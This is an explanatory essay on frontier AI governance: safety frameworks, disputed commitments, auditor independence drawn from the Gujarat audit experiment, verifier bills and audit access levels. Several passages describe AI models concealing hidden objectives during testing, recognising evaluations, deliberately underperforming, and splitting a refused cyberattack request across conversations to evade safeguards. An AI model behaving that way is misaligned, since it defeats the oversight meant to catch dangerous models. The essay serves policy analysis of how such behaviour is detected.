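The large gap in governance suggests that companies are failing to adopt practices that already exist. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, for example, although banks have had internal auditors for decades. Even the best commitments on measuring risk were poor, and the necessary methods may not exist yet. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6%.

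Every company scored below 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. Some commitments also became harder to check. Google DeepMind had promised to watch for AI that substantially accelerated AI research, such as by doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024. The next version of that promise compared the pace with unspecified "historical rates". xAI, which makes the Grok models, replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give them access to some documents.

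The study has limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks, so a careful company that publishes little could score below a careless one that promises a lot. They gave credit for having a process without judging its quality. SaferAI had also helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework, which came third. The ranking also depends on the method. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Findings that a commitment is missing are more reliable than the ranking, because a reader can check them against the frameworks and the quotations the researchers published.

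### Disputes over whether companies kept their word

Companies have also been accused of breaking clear rules they wrote themselves. Gallagher describes several cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies' promises. The group made some of the accusations itself, so it is arguing one side, but it includes the companies' replies.

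| Company | Commitment | Alleged breach | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Add safeguards against a model going rogue if its cybersecurity risk is "High" | Released GPT-5.3-Codex without them | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule applied only to models that can also act alone for long periods |
| Google | Repeat its evaluations after a material increase in performance | Released a much stronger "Deep Think" mode on the strength of an older model's evaluations | The older evaluations applied, and additional ones had confirmed that it was safe |
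| xAI | Not deploy a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK | Released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% | The limit did not apply to a coding model |

OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, but was treating it as High as a precaution. However, OpenAI interpreted its rule as requiring extra safeguards only if the model could act alone for long periods, which the company said it had no robust way to measure. According to Fortune, OpenAI clarified what this commitment meant in the model's own safety report. Two outside analysts concluded that the original wording was not ambiguous, but nobody had the authority to settle the question before release. After the Hugging Face hack, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented these safeguards.

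In Google's case, the published tests did not clearly support the company's conclusion. The new Deep Think scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where the model Google had evaluated scored 31.1%. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on that model. The additional evaluations may have justified the release, but if so, the public had not seen the important evidence.

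xAI's next model to raise the issue, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49% on MASK. It may really have been more honest than its predecessor. But xAI had chosen the test and the limit and ran the evaluation, so a pass by one percentage point is weak evidence.

Anthropic changed its safety rules but was not accused of breaking them. Its main framework had committed it to pause development if it could not make a model safe enough. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate document to satisfy the law, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the main framework and without binding safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained its reasons at length, whereas xAI and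 Google DeepMind had weakened their frameworks without clear justification.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But a strict rule that a developer enforces on itself can create this kind of pressure, which makes the developer more likely to vouch for a dangerous model. Its test results and assurances are then weaker evidence of safety.

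### What behavioural tests cannot rule out

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that a company's safety tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues but conceals, even if the company keeps every promise, publishes all its tests and lets outsiders repeat them. Most safety tests are behavioural, which means testers give the model tasks and observe what it does. A model that hides its goal whenever it is tested produces the same test results as a model that never had one.

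The formula for a developer's assurance also applies to test results. Suppose an overseer is 90% confident that a model has no hidden objective, and the model passes every test. If a model with a hidden objective would always pass, the overseer should remain 90% confident. If the tests would expose half of such models, confidence should rise to about 95%. Behavioural tests therefore provide some evidence unless concealment always works. But nobody knows how often it works, and repeating the tests doesn't help to find out. The rule of three assumes that trials resemble real use, but Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models could distinguish tests from real use.

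A safety claim is called *fragile* if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence, even if accurate, is the wrong sort to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. Claims about bias or resistance to particular attacks need not be fragile, because a tester can measure these properties directly.

Their *audit gap* is the difference between the access that a law's accepted evidence assumes and the access that independent evaluators can get. They rank access on five levels:

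1. the model's outputs only (black-box)
2. documents about the model as well
3. some of its internals (grey-box)
4. all of its internals and training data (white-box)
5. the powers of a state inspector

They then coded 21 laws, guidelines and company policies. Green means that evaluators already have enough access, amber that special arrangements could close the gap, and red that evaluators lack the necessary access at any useful scale. In their table, 16 of the 21 are amber and three are red, including SB 53 and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Singapore's voluntary testing scheme is part green and part amber, because its requirements are mostly things that testers can measure. They left a United Nations resolution uncoded.

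The coding is weaker than the argument. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text, and they wrongly state that SB 53 has no civil penalties. They refer to four red entries although their table has three, apparently because they counted SB 1047 twice. They also coded a United Arab Emirates strategy document amber without listing an access level for it.

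More seriously, the colours don't follow from the definition. SB 53 and Article 55 have the same access level in the table, outputs plus documents, and the paper assumes that evaluators can get the same access in every case. Yet SB 53 is red and Article 55 is amber. Seth and Sankarapu seem to have judged SB 53 by a claim they think it implies, that a model has no hidden objectives, rather than by the evidence it accepts. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk, which is a more modest demand. They acknowledge that many such laws deliberately regulate a company's process because nobody can guarantee the outcome.

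Looking inside the model might provide better evidence. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study of linear probes, simple programs that learn to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one response in a thousand is deceptive, about ten out of eleven flags would be false. In another study they cite, teams competed to find a model's hidden objective. Teams with interpretability tools beat a team that, unlike them, had no access to the training data, so the result does not show how much the tools themselves contributed.

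Critics reply that these methods are too immature for regulators to rely on, and Seth and Sankarapu largely agree. A developer could also train a model to satisfy the probe, which would make its safety claim more technical but still fragile. Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose voluntary trials before any legal requirement. They also advise lawmakers to stop treating behavioural tests as proof that hidden objectives are absent, which lawmakers can do now, however the technology develops.

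### The case for disclosure laws

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, recommended an approach called "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend it in *Trust but Verify*, an assessment of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, with Scott Singer as lead writer. They write that lawmakers risk entrenching rules that don't work if they act early and leaving the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence needed for better laws. Companies understand the technology best, so they design their own precautions and disclose their reasons, and the government can then investigate what they have said.

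The American Enterprise Institute likewise considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The four-fifths rule partly supports this argument, since companies still apply this 1978 fairness test to software that analyses video interviews. A rule listing the dangerous capabilities known in 2024 might by now focus companies on the wrong ones.

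Disclosure also creates commitments that can be enforced. Before OpenAI published its framework, nobody could have accused the company of omitting a safeguard the framework required. Stelling and colleagues could compare versions of Google DeepMind's framework because the company had published them. Under SB 53, a false statement about compliance can lead to a fine.

The fine is small, however. Gallagher put Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion in early 2026, or more than $1 million every half hour. If a company would gain $50 million by releasing a model on time without a promised safeguard, a single $1 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain, because it would still gain $49 million. Lawsuits and lost customers may cost it much more, but SB 53 does not guarantee either.

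A law that punishes companies for breaking promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic's separate compliance document looks like an example, although the company may have had other reasons for writing it. A company that replaces "will" with "may" in its commitments is harder to fine but no safer. Disclosure laws therefore need to require some minimum content. That requirement could be fairly general, such as having companies express each limit as a number or an observable event while letting them choose the limit.

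Ziosi and colleagues recognise some of these weaknesses. They list how detailed frameworks should be among the main decisions California still has to make, and say the state needs better ways to evaluate models and learn of serious incidents. Their defence of the law is not entirely independent. Singer and at least two other contributors had helped write the 2025 report that proposed the approach. Two people who worked on the Carnegie assessment have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and another has joined the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports. These connections don't make the argument wrong. However, "trust but verify" is a generous description of SB 53, because the law requires companies to publish but only permits the state to verify.

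In November 2026, California's government published recommendations that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline safety standards, and that it should require independent testing throughout a model's development and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature has not enacted these recommendations. California recently passed a law to license independent verification organisations, but developers can choose whether to use one (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

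## Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Licensing auditors does not make them independent if each developer still picks and pays its own. Under this arrangement, called the auditee-pays model, an auditor who reports honestly may lose the client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which auditors made far fewer false reports when the factories they audited no longer chose or paid them.

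### How competition rewards lenient auditors

Suppose the vendor of the fraud detector pays an auditor $100,000 a year. If a failing report would lose the auditor five years of work, reporting a failure honestly would cost it $500,000, even if nobody offers a bribe or mentions the next contract. Banning fees that depend on the result doesn't remove this pressure, because the vendor can pay this year's fee in full and hire another firm next year.

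Vendors can also look for a lenient auditor. Suppose nine auditors in ten fail every unreliable detector and the tenth passes everything. Suppose also that the agency is 80% confident that a detector is reliable before the audit. If somebody else assigns the auditor at random, an unreliable detector passes one time in ten, so a pass should raise the agency's confidence to about 98%. If vendors choose, every vendor with an unreliable detector can hire the lenient auditor. A pass should then leave the agency's confidence at 80%, unless it knows which auditor is lenient.

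A lenient audit firm takes clients from strict ones. It can also charge less, since an auditor who has decided the result in advance doesn't need to measure anything. Strict firms then have to relax their standards or lose the business.

Credit ratings provide some evidence of this. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If auditors were biased no matter how they were hired and paid, changing how they are paid would achieve little.

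### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. The plant hires an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The regulator can fine or close a plant that breaks the limits.

The system already had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. A plant could reportedly buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants that hired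 their own auditors paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

Just before the 2009 audit season, the researchers randomly chose half of 633 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for a new system. They then applied the same eligibility rules to both halves and dropped the plants that turned out not to need an audit. This left 233 plants in the new system and 240 in a comparison group that went on hiring its own auditors. For the 233, the researchers changed four things:

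- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool of money raised for the study.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds of such a *back-check* but not which readings it would cover.
- In the second year, they paid for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

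Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at some of the comparison plants. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems.

| | Auditors' readings within the legal limit | Back-checks within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

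The new system therefore eliminated about four fifths of the false reports of compliance. Auditors had apparently been cheating by inventing readings just under the legal limit, presumably because these were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. In the comparison group, their readings for particulate matter, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but back-checks found only 19% in that range. Under the new system, the auditors' figure fell to 39%, while back-checks found 14%, so some auditors were probably still inventing numbers.

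In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These 15 reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore can't have come from better firms joining the new system. The difference also suggests that auditors' bias depends on who hires and pays them.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with assigned auditors. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the smaller fall in air pollution could have been chance. One standard deviation of biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, was about 200 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment. If this measure fell by the average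 amount for water pollution, the reduction was about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit.

The average reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which polluted less but still exceeded the limit.

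The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. It kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report. It had also acted on violations, citing about a quarter of the plants in the year before the study and cutting off water or power to about one in ten. Honest audits would probably have had less effect if the regulator had ignored them.

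The reform did not lead more plants to submit to an audit. About three in ten plants in the new system filed no report in each of the two years, about the same share as before.

### Four changes at once

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test the parts separately. They also argue that each part depends on the others. A plant could secretly pay an assigned auditor to lie if nobody checked the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would have a reason to be known for leniency even with checks. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of measuring would still skimp on the work.

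Accuracy pay began a year later, which gives some evidence about its separate effect. When it began, reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, interrupting a steady decline. The timing is consistent with accuracy pay causing the jump, but the researchers did not randomise this change, so something else that happened between the two years might explain it.

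Auditors seem to have been thinking beyond the current year's fee. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking and analysing the samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees per plant, but the most accurate auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more than the least accurate. An auditor with typical costs who cared only about that year's income could therefore have made more by inventing readings and accepting the lowest fee. Many auditors probably feared that the regulator would ban them or that they would get no more work under the scheme. If so, an AI regulator that copied the bonuses but never removed bad auditors might still get inaccurate audits.

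### What carries over to AI

The experiment is strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can corrupt the auditors, and that reform can make the same auditors more honest. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and frontier AI differs from textile dyeing in ways that make the reform harder to copy.

The first difference is the number of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the scheme's first year, and more of them wanted the new work than the scheme could use. Far fewer organisations can test whether a frontier model would help someone build a biological weapon, and a lottery among all AI auditors might give that job to specialists in recruitment software. A regulator could draw lots among firms with the right expertise, but if only two exist, it may hesitate to ban either.

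Back-checks are also harder with AI. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, in the same places and with the same methods, usually within a couple of weeks, and compared the readings with a fixed legal limit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Two evaluators may reach different results because they used different prompts, or because the developer updated the model in between. A regulator that paid evaluators for agreeing with a second evaluator might reward both for missing the same danger.

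One way round this may be a theoretical proposal that Duflo and colleagues mention, in which the overseer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. This would be hard to do with a factory's emissions, but an AI regulator could train a hidden flaw into a copy of a model and give it to an auditor alongside ordinary models. The regulator would then know what the auditor should find. A good score would show that the auditor had looked carefully, though not that it could find flaws unlike the planted ones.

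### The case for licensed private verifiers

Under the leading American proposal, the state chooses an outcome, such as a low risk of catastrophe, and licenses private auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to judge whether developers achieve it. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", in which developers must pay for oversight by private regulators that the government licenses and holds accountable. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a version he calls "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into a model law.

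Like defenders of disclosure laws, these advocates argue that agencies know less than developers and that detailed rules soon go out of date. They say private verifiers work closer to the technology and that competition gives them a reason to improve their methods. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, for licensing verifiers instead of fixing technical standards in law. Fathom stresses that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice.

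This is a good argument against writing test methods into a statute. The argument from competition is weaker, because firms compete to give customers what they want, and under most of these schemes the developer is the customer. Gujarat's auditors also needed a licence, competed for clients and could lose their certification for lying, yet 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance. The licensing rules began to affect how they reported when somebody checked their work.

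### What the law says about IVOs

| Measure | Who chooses and pays the verifier | Who licenses it | What certification earns in court | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's AI law | Developer | Consumer-protection department | Some help, but not complete protection | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| California's SB 813 | Developer | Attorney general | A shield from liability for harm | Failed |
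| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developer | A new under secretary of commerce | No protection listed in the official summary | Not enacted |

Connecticut has gone furthest, according to AI Frontiers. Its law sets up a multi-year pilot in which the consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have offered developers much more, because those that met an accredited private body's standards could have escaped liability for harm their products caused. In both cases, the official who approves a verifier could presumably withdraw that approval. California's new voluntary licensing law is separate from SB 813. Virginia has so far only told a state commission to study the model.

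A legal shield gives developers a reason to volunteer for verification, but it also increases the damage a lenient verifier can do. If a company can escape lawsuits by finding a verifier lenient enough to certify it, the people it harms lose their chance to prove in court that the verifier was wrong. Connecticut's weaker benefit is safer because a court can still hear evidence against the certificate.

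The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make verification compulsory for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether its precautions were adequate, including for models it uses only internally. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July, and LegiScan lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

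Some of its provisions address known weaknesses of commissioned audits. An IVO would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, whereas PwC's written answers about Facebook reached the FTC through Facebook. The developer would have to give the IVO unredacted records, and the report would have to describe any significant limit on access. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry.

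The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was misleading, it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete, among other reasons. An IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it showed that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give an IVO a strong reason to record the problems it finds.

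The strength of an IVO's incentive to be honest depends on its client list. Suppose an IVO has five equally valuable clients, and a lenient report would keep one that it would otherwise lose. If the government finds out, the IVO loses all five. By the honesty condition given earlier, the IVO gains nothing from leniency if the chance of discovery is at least one in five. But an IVO with a single client has nothing else to lose, so it would gain from leniency unless discovery were certain. Only a handful of companies are large enough for the bill to require an IVO, so many IVOs could depend on one or two clients.

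The House of Representatives bill would make licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since one lawsuit could destroy them. But the immunity means an IVO would have little to lose except its licence.

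The bill also has something like a back-check. The under secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, but could do so by telling the developer to obtain one, and the bill does not require a different IVO to carry it out. In Gujarat, by contrast, the colleges that did the back-checks never audited the plants in the study.

IVOs would also lack a fixed standard like Gujarat's pollution limits. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Each IVO would propose its own methods for judging this, subject to the under secretary's approval. Two honest IVOs could disagree widely, and a developer could hire the more optimistic one.

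A separate section of the bill would require a wider group of developers to pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. They could not make the fee depend on the result or use an auditor in which they had a financial interest, but they could switch auditors the following year. For IVOs, the bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules to the under secretary. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that it lacks truly independent verification and records made as events happen.

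OpenAI has endorsed parts of the bill, including mandatory audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company may sincerely want scrutiny, but it would also have gained from a single federal standard. The July version barred states from imposing new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says this clause targeted laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

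Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version does not override stronger state laws and that Obernolte has not formally joined it. The bill still relies on IVOs, and the paper mentions no change in who hires them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act uses IVOs too, but would also require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies, so developers would no longer choose their auditors.

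Developers may start hiring auditors before Congress acts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The agreement is not binding, as *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) notes, and the companies will hire the auditors themselves.

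### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment. Under this proposal, a federal clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors, assign them to audits and collect fees from the industry. Developers could no longer reward a lenient auditor with repeat business. New auditing firms would also have income before any developer trusted them, which might help relieve the shortage of auditors.

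The fee would be optional, which could undo much of the benefit. Companies that expect a good result would join, while those with something to hide could stay out or hire their own auditors. A buyer or regulator could treat refusal as a bad sign, but they would have to give up products they may badly want. A compulsory fee would prevent companies from opting out, but it would need an act of Congress. The Gujarat experiment provides no evidence either way, because the researchers raised the money themselves and assigned plants to the scheme without asking the plants' consent.

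A large company could also pressure the clearinghouse by threatening to withdraw its fee. If six companies each provided a sixth of the budget, the clearinghouse might be reluctant to assign any of them an auditor that company disliked. Assigning auditors at random from a published list would make it harder for the clearinghouse's staff to give in.

### Inspecting the auditors

Developers could instead hire their own auditors while a public body inspects the auditors' work. Financial auditing works roughly like this in the United States. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit board that decides who may audit, investigates their work and can fine them. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting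 firms.

Inspection needs fewer experts than repeating every audit, and Gujarat's back-checks suggest that it can change behaviour. But the accounting board still let companies hire and pay their auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Financial inspectors can compare an audit with detailed accounting rules. An inspector of AI audits, however, could confirm that an auditor had run the tests it listed but would have little basis for ruling that they were the wrong tests.

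Public bodies also make mistakes. *Outsider Oversight* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which regularly tests facial recognition software for the US government, failed for years to measure differences in accuracy between ethnic groups. Some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. The agency changed its tests after outside researchers exposed the problem in commercial products. The Federation of American Scientists adds that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so a board that answers to the president might treat a favoured company leniently.

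### Cooling-off periods

Assigning auditors or inspecting their work does not remove their personal ties to developers. An evaluator may own shares in a developer they once worked for, have close friends at one or hope to work for one next year. The later careers of some contributors to the Carnegie assessment of SB 53 show that the hope of a job is realistic. An evaluator who wants such a job may soften a report even if the developer has no say in who audits it.

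A cooling-off rule could bar evaluators from auditing a company they had recently left, or from joining one they had recently audited. The European Union already applies a similar rule to firms that audit online platforms. Such a rule would shrink the pool of auditors. Suppose 200 people are qualified to audit frontier models, and 60 of them left a developer in the past two years. A two-year ban on auditing any developer would remove 30% of the pool, including many with the most up-to-date knowledge. A ban that covered only the former employer would shrink the pool much less, as would a requirement to sell shares, but neither would prevent an evaluator from favouring a future employer.

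Limits on how long an auditor can keep a client are a weaker remedy. Three former chairs of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation for financial auditors, but Congress left it out of Sarbanes-Oxley. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting. A plant that had to change auditors could look for another lenient one.

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

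AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead of IVOs. A developer would have to find an insurer willing to cover the harm its models might cause, and the insurer would inspect the company and set the price. Developers could still shop for the cheapest insurer, but an insurer that was too lenient or charged a dangerous company too little would eventually lose its own money. An IVO under the July bill would be immune from nearly all such losses.

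Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, and no such records exist for AI catastrophes. Suppose ten companies have each run frontier models for five years without causing a disaster that costs $1 billion. By the rule of three, 50 company-years without a disaster let an insurer be 95% confident only that the risk is below 6% per company per year. A cautious insurer might therefore charge $60 million a year for $1 billion of cover. An insurer that estimated the risk at 1 in 10,000 would charge about $100,000 plus expenses and win most of the customers. Its estimate would probably seem right for years, and its managers could collect their bonuses and leave before anyone found out whether it was.

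Because the policy has a limit, the insurer also has no financial reason to pay for precautions that would only make the worst disasters less severe. An insurer that covers up to $1 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion. Insurance would work better for common, smaller harms, such as an AI agent that deletes a customer's files. Insurers could soon build up records of those, but the records might be of little help in estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

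## Giving outsiders the means to check

Even an honest auditor whom the developer neither chose nor paid can miss a danger if the developer shows them too little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators of frontier AI had the same access as ordinary users. During 2026 some developers let evaluators work inside the company, and engineers greatly reduced the resources needed to prove which model had produced a given answer.

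### What each kind of access can test

*Black-box access* lets a tester send inputs and see outputs, which is enough to check many claims. The benefits agency can test the vendor's 99% figure by running 2,000 closed claims through the fraud detector without knowing how it works. An evaluator can ask a frontier model to write a program that exploits a security flaw, then see whether the program works. A working program shows that the model has the ability, but the evaluator learns less from a failure, because the model may have refused, a separate filter may have blocked the answer, or a better-worded request might have succeeded.

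*Grey-box access* adds some of the system's internals. The agency might see which fields in a claim most affect the detector's score. If staff fill in one of those fields only after opening an investigation, the detector's accuracy on closed claims is a poor predictor of its accuracy on new ones. With a frontier model, an evaluator could switch off the filters to see what would happen if they failed, or train the model briefly on examples of a task. If that training raises its score sharply, the model could probably do more than it had shown.

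*White-box access* covers all of the internals and the training data. With it, the agency could check whether the vendor had trained the detector on any of the 2,000 test claims. An evaluator could also look inside a model for signs of a hidden objective, though the methods for this are still immature. Evaluators with this access can read the hundreds of billions of numbers in a frontier model, but they are still far from understanding them.

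Even with white-box access to one model, an auditor can't tell whether the company has trained another or whether its executives followed their own release rules. To check, the auditor needs records of computing power, minutes of meetings and interviews with staff. This is why Seth and Sankarapu's scale for measuring the audit gap has the powers of a state inspector as its highest level.

### Four ways to audit the wrong thing

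An auditor can assess a system correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds.

*Portfolio blindness* means examining the most visible system and missing a riskier one. An auditor might find that a company's public chatbot is well controlled but miss a stronger model that the company's engineers use and that can change the company's code.

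*Configuration drift* makes a correct finding out of date. Suppose an auditor tests a model that can only chat, and a month later the company lets it send emails and run programs. The model is the same, but it can now do much more harm. Similarly, Boeing studied MCAS failures, then made the software more powerful without repeating the study.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe, which Brundage and colleagues call *non-compositional safety*. For example, a model may refuse to plan a cyberattack in one conversation, but a program that splits the attack into innocent-looking steps and sends each to the model in a separate conversation may still get the whole plan.

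The fourth error, *boundary mismatch*, concerns security. A company may protect its public service well but store the model itself carelessly. A thief who copies the model can run it without the filters the auditor tested. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

### What each assurance level leaves on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much they checked and how much they accepted on the company's word. Their cost estimates are rough.

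| Level | Duration | Access | Cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, with a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Possible already |
| 2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box, internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box, and any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
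| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At level 1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, try to bypass the safeguards, and interview a few senior staff. They can switch off filters and read the model's written reasoning. But they accept most of what the company says, including its account of how it trained the model, and they would probably miss any system the company didn't mention.

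Brundage and colleagues consider METR's review of an Anthropic report one of the first audits at this level. METR is a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, and the report covered the risk that Anthropic's models might commit sabotage. According to METR, Anthropic's non-public evidence consisted of internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with employees. All of it came from Anthropic, so none was independent, although METR also drew on its own earlier tests of Claude models.

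Level 2 auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests and compare its release decisions with its rules. They also look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming, and check that the model they audited is the one customers use. This should catch sloppiness and selective reporting of good results. An auditor who sampled Boeing's records might have found the test pilot's disastrous simulator session, which appeared in at least six internal documents. Level 2 auditors still have to assume that the records they sample are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

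At level 3, the auditors follow major decisions as the company makes them and may examine anything. They account for the company's computing power, so that a large secret training run would leave an unexplained gap. Someone other than the company has to fund the audits. The auditors still assume that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment, and outsiders have to assume that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent.

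Level 4 is for a company or country that would cheat if it could. Several teams, independent of one another, would make surprise inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues think an agreement on AI between the United States and China might need this. The auditors would take almost nothing on the company's word, but an unknown method of evasion or a flaw in the cryptography could still defeat them.

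The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Several contributors work at organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain from demand for audits. The recommendation is still modest, since level 2 cannot rule out fraud.

Each level also combines length, access and breadth, which don't always go together. An evaluator may have an employee's access but only enough time to study one question. A buyer who hears that a developer passed a level 2 audit would still need to ask which systems it covered.

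### Evaluators inside the company

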